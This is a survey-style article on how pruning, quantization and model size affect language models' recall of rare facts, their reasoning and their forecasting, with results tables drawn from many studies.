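The evidence on languages is also mixed. When Wen's team pruned Qwen3 8B, its accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that quantizing Llama 3.3 70B with English calibration text did not disproportionately harm its performance in other languages. Calibrating with text in those languages did not significantly improve performance in them. The two studies differ in model size, method and severity of compression,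 any of which could explain the different results.

Across these studies, a model's uncertainty about an item seems to predict damage more consistently than the item's rarity does. The answers that change are those where the original model's top choice was only slightly more probable than the next, and the images that pruned classifiers mislabel are those that were already hard to classify before pruning. Models are often uncertain about rare items, which would explain why those items are frequently affected, but a model can also be confident about a rare fact or uncertain about a common one.

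### Calibration, retraining and what comes back

The choice of method and model can matter more than the amount of compression. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma 3 4B that produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and changed nearly the same share of tokens. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8. In von Rad's tests, after Wanda removed 50% of the weights, Llama 3.1 8B kept a quarter of its GSM8K score and Qwen2.5 7B kept 87%.

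Calibration data also affect which abilities survive. Von Rad and colleagues raised the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% relative to their previous scores by calibrating on reasoning text. Zhou and colleagues found that factual recall depended more on the amount of calibration data than other abilities did, whereas reasoning depended most on numerical precision. A developer who calibrates only on mathematics when pruning a model may therefore preserve its mathematical ability but lose other abilities that nobody tested.

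Retraining can recover much of the average accuracy lost to pruning. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) describes repairing LLaMA-7B after half of its weights were pruned. Mean accuracy on common-sense tests was 60.0% before pruning, 54.1% after it and 58.8% after the repair, which recovers 80% of the loss. The choice of retraining data also matters. *PASER* (2025) reports that pruning harms language modelling, common sense, mathematics and code by different amounts, and that retraining on a whole dataset or an even sample of it often gives poor results.

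Salim and colleagues got the best recovery by retraining on examples of instructions and responses. This would make sense if pruning had mainly damaged the model's ability to respond, or had caused it to rank answers it still holds lower, because such examples cannot restore an erased fact, such as a person's birthplace, that none of them mentions. Reasoning can also remain weak after much heavier retraining. Developers cut Llama 3.1 from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion, then retrained it by distillation from the original. Of two versions, the one better at reasoning scored 58.0% on MMLU, close to the original's 61.4%, but only 51.6% on GSM8K, compared with the original's 76.8%.

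## How recall of rare facts depends on model size

A model can recall an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure chemist's birthplace, only if it has stored that fact, and its number of parameters limits how much it can store. Small models therefore fall furthest behind large ones on rare facts. Models with a few billion parameters answer nearly all common questions correctly but miss almost all the obscure ones that only models with about a trillion parameters get right. A small model can find many of the missing facts with a search engine, although a large model can use one too.

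### Bits per parameter

Researchers measure stored facts in bits. Identifying a birth city picked at random from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, but the other details were random, so a model could not infer them. The researchers then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to answer as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times.

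Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much a trained model helped compress them. For example, a token chosen at random from 2,048 equally likely options takes 11 bits to record. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/4, recording it takes only 2 bits, so the model holds the other 9. As the team added strings, the total number of bits the model held rose until it reached its capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised that capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

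The difference probably comes from what the models had to do. Morris's models reproduced strings in the form they had seen. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to attach each value to a name and produce it in many wordings, and they used some of their capacity on the sentences themselves. The figure depends on the set-up, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels.

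For facts, 2 bits is the more relevant figure, but it is a best case. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, the models stored only a twentieth as much about people whose facts appeared 100 times. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

The five random facts in each biography carry 46.6 bits in total, or about 9 each. If we allow 10 bits per fact, to leave a little room for the name, the capacities are:

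| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts in 1 billion parameters | Facts in 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 | 200 million | 200 billion |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 | 100 million | 100 billion |
| 100 times, amid useless text | 0.05 | 5 million | 5 billion |

In the earlier example of a billion facts, the larger model would have room for all of them under any of these conditions, and the smaller one for 0.5% to 20%. Real models hold fewer facts because they also need parameters for grammar and skills. The right-hand column is also a long extrapolation, since the largest set of biographies held about a billion bits, enough to fill a 500-million-parameter model.

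Rounding the parameters of these models to four bits reduced their capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Ordinary models usually lose little from the same rounding, which may mean they store far fewer facts for their size.

### Counting the relevant documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the team found evidence that the link was causal. The pattern held across several question sets and for models of up to 176 billion parameters.

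Larger models did better on questions with few relevant documents in their training data. But by one estimate, the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer those questions well.

### Seven levels of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of obscurity. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. Most of the hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or ask what a particular computer scientist works on. Li later found that 89 questions were ambiguous or wrong and left them out of the scores.

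The table gives the percentage of correct answers from three Llama models, with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek models. The largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Level | Example | 1 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 87 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
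| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 13 | 51 | 81 | 96 | 97 |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 5 | 26 | 57 | 89 | 96 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 0 | 3 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0 | 1 | 5 | 23 | 46 |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Average | | 24 | 39 | 52 | 69 | 77 |

The gap varies widely by level. The model with 8 billion parameters gets 97% as many answers right as the largest model at levels 1 and 2, but only 27% as many at level 4 and 4% at level 5. Across all the open models, a tenfold increase in parameters helped most at level 4, where it added 30 points. It added 7 points at level 1, where even tiny models do well, and 2 points at level 7, where nearly every model fails.

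Low scores at the hardest levels may reflect luck. SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, also scored 18% at level 7. Li did not penalize wrong answers and gave half marks for naming a researcher's field without supporting detail, so a model could earn marks by guessing the field.

Li fitted a line to the average scores of 93 models with downloadable weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

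average score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). It predicts a score of 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for 1 trillion. On this test, the smallest of these models captures a third of what the largest can recall. That is well below the shares calculated earlier from loss curves, even the 57% measured against a model with 100 million parameters. The share depends on the mix of questions, and a test with more obscure questions would lower it.

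### How much of the trend Li built in

Li sorted the questions into levels using six reference models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. A question's level was that of the weakest reference model to answer it correctly, or level 7 if all six failed. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly but a stronger one did not, which removed about 15% of candidates.

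Li's reason was that such reversals usually come from ambiguous questions. But the reference models come from three companies and were trained on different text, so a smaller one may correctly recall a fact that a larger one doesn't. Dropping all the reversals makes recall look more dependent on size than it is.

The sorting also nearly guarantees that the reference models' scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of their size. By construction, the weakest model passes only level 1, the next passes levels 1 and 2, and so on. If they answered the same way again, the first five would average 14%, 29%, 43%, 57% and 71%. They have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, so each is 4 to 15 times larger than the one before. The figure of 15.9 points therefore partly reflects Li's choice of reference models.

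The other 88 models in the fit provide better evidence, because they were not used in the sorting and still fall near the line. When Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Models from different developers evidently acquire facts in a similar order as size increases. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Li did not design, also follow the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.90), but only ten models had published scores.

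The method is much less reliable for models whose size is unknown. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-analysed Li's first version, removing 131 doubtful questions and correcting a mismatch between the scoring in the paper and in the code. These changes lowered the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of such models, and then simplified the scoring. The revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

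How often a model declines to answer also affects its score. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 73% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 51%. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the level 5 questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, so Sonnet 4 may still have stored many of the answers.

### Inactive parameters and newer models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. Such a model may have hundreds of billions of parameters but use only about 20 billion for each token. In Li's data, total parameter count predicted these models' scores better than the number of parameters used per token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41.

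Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have similar numbers of active parameters. When they instead compared errors in predicted size, using the first version's results, the active number was only about 13% worse. Other evidence still supports using the total. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. A model that takes little compute to run can therefore store as much knowledge as one that takes much more, provided that there is enough memory to hold all its parameters.

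Newer models do not seem to store more facts for their size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, the average score rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no rise. The rise would have been 1.29 points a month if recall had improved as fast as the Densing Law describes for general capability. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result in several ways, including leaving out the reference models, and it held each time.

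The data do not rule out slow progress. At the top of the interval, a year's improvement would raise recall as much as making the model 1.8 times larger. But any advantage in recall that a small model from 2026 has over its predecessors is evidently much smaller than its advantage on many other tests.

### Size and frequency together

A subject's fame only roughly predicts whether a model can recall a particular fact about it. For the well-known institutions and places in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge may appear in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, perhaps because catalogues often list those years. They did worse than prominence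 would suggest on the founding years of towns.

Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether the 8,913 references existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether they were relevant. In a sample that people also checked, the service never accepted an invented reference.

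The team fitted a sigmoid to the results from 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Wang's token curves. Quality runs from 0 to 1. The formula gives these values, of which the last column is an extrapolation:

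| Published works on the topic | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

A model with 10 billion parameters has about a third of the trillion-parameter model's score on the most common topic but only a tenth on the rarest. The coefficients also give a rate of exchange. Ten times as many parameters raise quality as much as a topic with 1,600 times as many published works. (The number of works is a loose measure of how often text mentions a given reference, because each new paper also adds a new reference to remember.)

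Recall of the rarest topics would take enormous models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith's team estimates that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion.)

Small models recalled mainly the most cited papers. The median citation count of correct references was 2,419 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion. The smallest models filled in a template. Only 22 of the 215 references from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were the same book with different years.

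The formula explains 60% of the variation, and size alone explains 42 percentage points of that. Models of the same size but with different training differed in quality by up to 0.23. The test is also rather lenient because a model could give any ten references. A model that can recall ten papers on climate change can get full marks even if it can't recall the other million.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

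Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, challenge the idea that wrong answers show missing knowledge. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models in two ways:

- To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. Success on either task counted.
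- To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first show there. The model had to get all four right.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped with only 5–20% of those they had not stored.

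Rarity also had its largest effect on recall in these models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones.

The finding does not hold for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor worked out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The smallest model had therefore stored at most 15% of these facts, about a sixth of what the strongest models had stored, and the 27-billion-parameter model at most 77%, about four fifths of what the strongest had. Better prompts and longer reasoning can help a small model use what it has stored, but most of its failures on these facts occur because it has not stored them. Failed recall caused a larger share of the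 errors in larger Gemma models.

The size of the recall problem depends partly on the definitions. A model needs one success to count as having stored a fact, but four to count as able to recall it. If it passed each question 92% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 72% of the time. The passage may also help a model guess, although the team tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

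Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers usually include it in training text and its subjects are fairly prominent. GPT-5 correctly answered 80% of Li's questions at level 5, 44% at level 6 and 17% at level 7. Models may have stored some of the facts they failed to recall, but across 30 pairs of models in Li's test, reasoning before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and did not help at level 7. Even the strongest models have therefore probably not stored most level 7 facts.

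### Looking facts up

A small model that lacks a fact can still use that fact if it appears in the prompt. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy less dependent on how often the training text had covered a fact. This fits the earlier result that pruning harms a model's recall more than its ability to use information in the prompt.

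How much of the gap closes depends on how often the search succeeds, how well the model uses the result, and whether the large model can search too. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80% of level 4 questions and 50% of level 6 questions. Suppose also that, when given the right passage, the model with 8 billion parameters answers correctly 90% of the time and the one with 1.6 trillion 95% of the time. Otherwise, they rely on memory. The success rates are invented, but the scores from memory are Li's.

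| | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, from memory | 26% | 1% |
| 8 billion parameters, with search | 79% | 46% |
| 1.6 trillion parameters, from memory | 96% | 46% |
| 1.6 trillion parameters, with search | 99% | 72% |

With search, the small model closes three quarters of its gap with the unaided large model at level 4, and all of it at level 6. If both models can search, the gap at level 6 narrows only from 45 points to 26, because the large model can still answer from memory when the search fails.

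The best evidence on how retrieval interacts with model size comes from small models. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and gave them document collections of different sizes. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in smaller models with less training, but it raised accuracy most in larger models with more training. Both can happen because a higher probability improves accuracy only when the correct answer overtakes the wrong ones. If a wrong answer stays at 0.30, a small model whose probability for the right answer rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, still answers wrongly, while a larger model that goes from 0.25 to 0.35 now answers correctly.

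*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review, warns against treating retrieval as a simple substitute for model size, since larger models may need retrieved facts less but use them better. A comparison of retrieval and size also has to include the storage needed for the documents and the computation needed to search them and process longer prompts. One study in the review used a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

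Some gaps in a model's knowledge don't depend on its size. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists facts that change over time among those that models persistently get wrong. No model, whatever its size, can recall an event that happened after its training ended, so large and small models both need to search for it.

A small model also has to recognize when to search. When Google's smaller Gemma models lacked the answer to one of Li's questions at levels 5 to 7, they gave a wrong answer 89–97% of the time instead of declining to answer. A developer can make the program search before answering any factual question, but that is harder when a fact becomes relevant unprompted, midway through an argument. For example, a large model that has stored an obscure side effect may bring it up while discussing a patient's symptoms, while a small model that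 hasn't stored it may not search for it.

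## How far small models catch up in reasoning and forecasting

Small models have improved greatly at mathematics, and special training can put a small model ahead of a much larger one at forecasting. But when two models have had similar training, the larger one usually still does better, and its lead is wider on harder problems. This suggests that the lead doesn't come only from the rare facts a large model stores, because some of these problems require few facts. A competition mathematics problem states almost everything the solver needs apart from some standard techniques. Forecasting also limits the role of stored facts, since no model can have memorized an event that happened after its training ended, though background knowledge still helps.

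### The Densing Law

The best-known estimate of how fast small models are improving comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same test score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

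The researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve much like Hoffmann's to their loss on worked answers to the test questions. They then fitted a sigmoid relating this loss to test scores, using larger models because most of the reference models did no better than guessing. To find a model's effective size, they use the sigmoid to convert its score to a loss, then the first curve to convert that loss to a number of parameters.

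Across 29 open models and five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the published version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score shrinks by a factor of 11 in one year and more than 100 in two.

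The method extrapolates the reference curve far beyond its data. The largest model Xiao's team rated has 405 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest reference model. The calculation also assumes that every reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, which sets a minimum loss for reference models of any size. As a model trained on more text approaches that minimum, its effective size grows without limit. Part of the rise in density therefore reflects longer training. The first Llama models trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and more text can close only part of the gap between a small model and a large one. Xiao's team also acknowledges that some developers tune their models to popular tests, and that test questions may leak into training data.

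Compressing a large model does not usually raise its density. All but one of the pruned or distilled models the team checked had a lower density than the original.

### New small models and old large ones

The Densing Law compares new models with old ones. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, has 35% as many parameters as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, but did about as well. This shows that the older model used its parameters inefficiently, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the best large model of early 2024 would fit into 2.4 billion parameters.

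The law even assumes that the gap between contemporaries stays the same. According to Tsinghua University, its core hypothesis is that fully trained models of different sizes have equal density if developers make them in the same way. Suppose that density doubles for a model with 8 billion parameters and for one with 800 billion. The small model is now worth 16 billion reference parameters and the large one 1.6 trillion, still a hundred times as many. (Their scores may move closer together, but only because both are nearing the top of the test.)

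The same caution applies to estimates of progress in training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined about 40 tests into one capability scale and estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. This estimate also compares new models with old ones, but measuring how much of a large model's ability fits into a small one requires comparing models of the same generation.

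### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and several much smaller student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning produced the large model's reasoning ability. Training rewarded an experimental version, R1-Zero, only for correct answers in the right format, and its score on the 2024 AIME math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its size stayed the same.

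The students trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions that the large model had written out, and did not go through reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the four students built on Qwen models. MATH-500 has easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four choices, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
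|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, 671 billion | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student reaches 86% of R1's score on the easier mathematics problems but only 36% on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter student, a twentieth of R1's size, reaches 97% of R1's score on the easier problems and 91% on AIME. On the science questions, where guessing would score 25%, the smallest student achieves 19% of R1's improvement over guessing and the 32-billion-parameter student achieves 80%.

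Science questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, so missing facts may explain much of the gap in science. They are less likely to explain the gap in programming, where the smallest student scored only 26% of what R1 did. The two smallest students started from models specialized in mathematics, while the other two started from general models, and this difference may have hurt the small ones in programming. But that specialization should have helped them on AIME, a mathematics test, and they still fell well behind.

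AIME problems are public, so a model may have seen some of the 2024 ones in training. But the gap was proportionally even wider when Fu's team tested the smallest and largest of these students on a different selection of AIME problems. Shen's 2026 tests also showed a large gap in mathematics between newer Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Extra thinking time

A small model is cheap to run, so a user can let it try a problem many times and take the most common answer. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the students' scores rise as follows:

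| Student | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 |

With voting over 64 answers, the 7-billion-parameter student catches up with the 32-billion-parameter one and beats a single attempt by R1. (The competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.) But R1 is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so 64 answers from the small student take about 12 times as much computation as one answer of the same length from R1. Voting also helps the large model, and raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

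Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and its mistakes are all different, voting will almost always pick the right answer. But if it finds the right answer in 2% of attempts and makes the same mistake in 20%, voting will almost always pick the mistake. Extra attempts therefore help a small model most on problems it already solves fairly often.

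### How accurately models of different sizes forecast

Researchers usually judge forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster can't average zero on uncertain events. If events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, the average score is 0.16.

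Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked models for probabilities on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without letting them search for news. On about 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, long after the Qwen2.5 models' training data ended, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.234 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.210. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the small model captured 40% of the large one's improvement over that baseline.

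That baseline is easy to beat, however. Always predicting the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes scored 0.216, better than the small model and about as well as the large one. The gap between the two models also varied by subject. In geopolitics, the small model scored 0.149 and the large one 0.143, though on only 34 questions. In science and technology, they scored 0.274 and 0.179. Claude models did better, at 0.183 to 0.192, but Anthropic has not disclosed their sizes, and their training data are more recent.

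Two OpenAI reasoning models show a gap in the same direction. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.163 for o4-mini on one set of questions, with standard errors of about 0.02. OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes either, but o4-mini is probably the smaller one, judging by its name.

### Small models trained to forecast

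Training on past events can improve a small model's forecasts more than a large increase in size. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 questions about past events. The model saw only information from before the forecast date and reasoned through four separate forecasts for each question. The researchers scored each forecast against what happened, then trained the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

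The table gives results on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Within each group of forecasts with similar stated probabilities, the calibration error is the difference between the stated probability and how often the events happened. If events given an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time, that group's error is 0.20.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.247 | 0.218 |
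| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained to forecast | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Before this training, the small model's improvement over always predicting 50% was only 7% of the large model's. Afterwards, it was almost twice the large model's. Training halved the calibration error, while model size made little difference to it. The two models also differ less in computation than in storage, because the larger one is a mixture of experts that uses about 22 billion parameters per token.

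This is good evidence that the small model's ordinary forecasts understated what it could do. But the larger model did not get the same training, so the result can't show that the two would forecast equally well with the same training. The researchers also work for the company that developed the method.

Other teams have trained models of similar size, but their results support different conclusions. In Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 improved from 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions. This was better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, but the smaller model's result combined seven forecasts for each question. Market prices did better than both, at 0.151. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), concludes that this result suggests, but doesn't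 establish, that training can partly make up for a model's small size.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used per token, scored 0.254 (lower is better) when it had to search for its own evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading large model, scored 0.256 with the same tools at about 20 times the cost. Both did slightly worse than always saying 50%, while the market's forecasts scored 0.189. When the models could see the market price, they all gave forecasts close to it. Similar scores are weak evidence that a small model has caught up with a large one if neither can forecast the questions or if both are copying the same answer.

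The training method also affects whether a small model's probabilities are usable. A common form of reinforcement learning divides each score by the spread of scores across attempts at the same question, which weakens the penalty for a very confident mistake. In the 2025 experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% when the model was trained this way, compared with 8% when it was trained without the division.

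### Searching for evidence and naming the outcome

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models forecast an event at several dates beforehand, using an archive of news up to each date. Many of their questions have more than two possible outcomes, so they add up the squared errors across all outcomes, and lower scores are better. Giving every outcome equal probability scores 0.771, and market prices score 0.498.

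Searching helped all 12 models tested and narrowed the gap between the best and the worst from 0.246 to 0.145. This suggests that part of the gap came from knowledge that a weaker model can look up. The rest remained even though every model could search the same archive.

Training can close much of that remaining gap. In Ye, Zhang and colleagues' *AlphaBet* (2026), training improved the score of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.626 on the same test. GLM-5, a larger and newer model from the same developer, scored 0.625 without such training. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.554. Training raised GLM-4.5-Air's improvement over a forecast of equal probabilities from 18% to 67% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The researchers also swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models, and found that training had improved both the search and the judgement.

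Smaller models are further behind. *Forecast-Dojo* trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on the research and forecasts of one with 235 billion. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), only a little better than assigning equal probabilities to every answer. On yes-or-no questions it scored 0.539, worse than the 0.500 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

A forecaster may also have to come up with the possible outcomes itself. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 50,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The model gives one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so higher scores are better here.

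On 302 new questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored better than gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters, and named the right outcome more often than the Qwen3 model with 235 billion. Some other large models were more accurate, and a few were also ahead on Metaculus questions. All the models received relevant passages from news articles, which had raised accuracy considerably in earlier tests. The small model was therefore competitive when given relevant news, but we can infer little from these results about how much it knew from memory.

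### When the larger model forecasts worse

A larger model is not always the better forecaster. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of future values. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed them, more capable models tended to make worse long-range forecasts (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62). When growth was linear before a similar fall, more capable models tended to forecast better (+0.61).

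In a separate comparison by size, the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters made bigger errors than the one with 70 billion on the epidemics that reversed. Post-training also increased errors, by at least tenfold on 41% of these series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

The problem lies at the upper end of the forecast range. Suppose cases have been doubling every week. A large model estimates a 10% chance of more than 100,000 cases, and a small one estimates a 10% chance of more than 5,000. If the epidemic then collapses to 50 cases, the large model's error on that upper estimate is about twenty times as big, because it detected the growth and extended it too far. A yes-or-no question such as "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?" hides the difference, since the Brier score for one question can't exceed 1.

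The pattern also appeared in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Background knowledge sometimes corrected it. When the researchers named the country and start date of a series of COVID-19 cases, the more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones. Naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference, even though the models could identify them when asked.

### A small reasoning core

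Some researchers believe that reasoning needs few parameters and that large models use most of theirs to store facts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the part worth keeping a "cognitive core". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that a model with about a billion parameters could eventually reason well and look up the facts it lacks. On this view, today's models are so large mainly because they memorize a lot of low-quality internet text.

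Small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests but hardly at all on recalling obscure facts. Li's explanation is that developers have learned to use parameters more efficiently for procedures and language, but not for storing facts.

Small models also need little training to reason better. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report a notable improvement after distillation on fewer than 920 examples. The distilled model tried more approaches and checked its thinking more often. Because so few examples can't teach much new mathematics, they probably brought out abilities the model already had.

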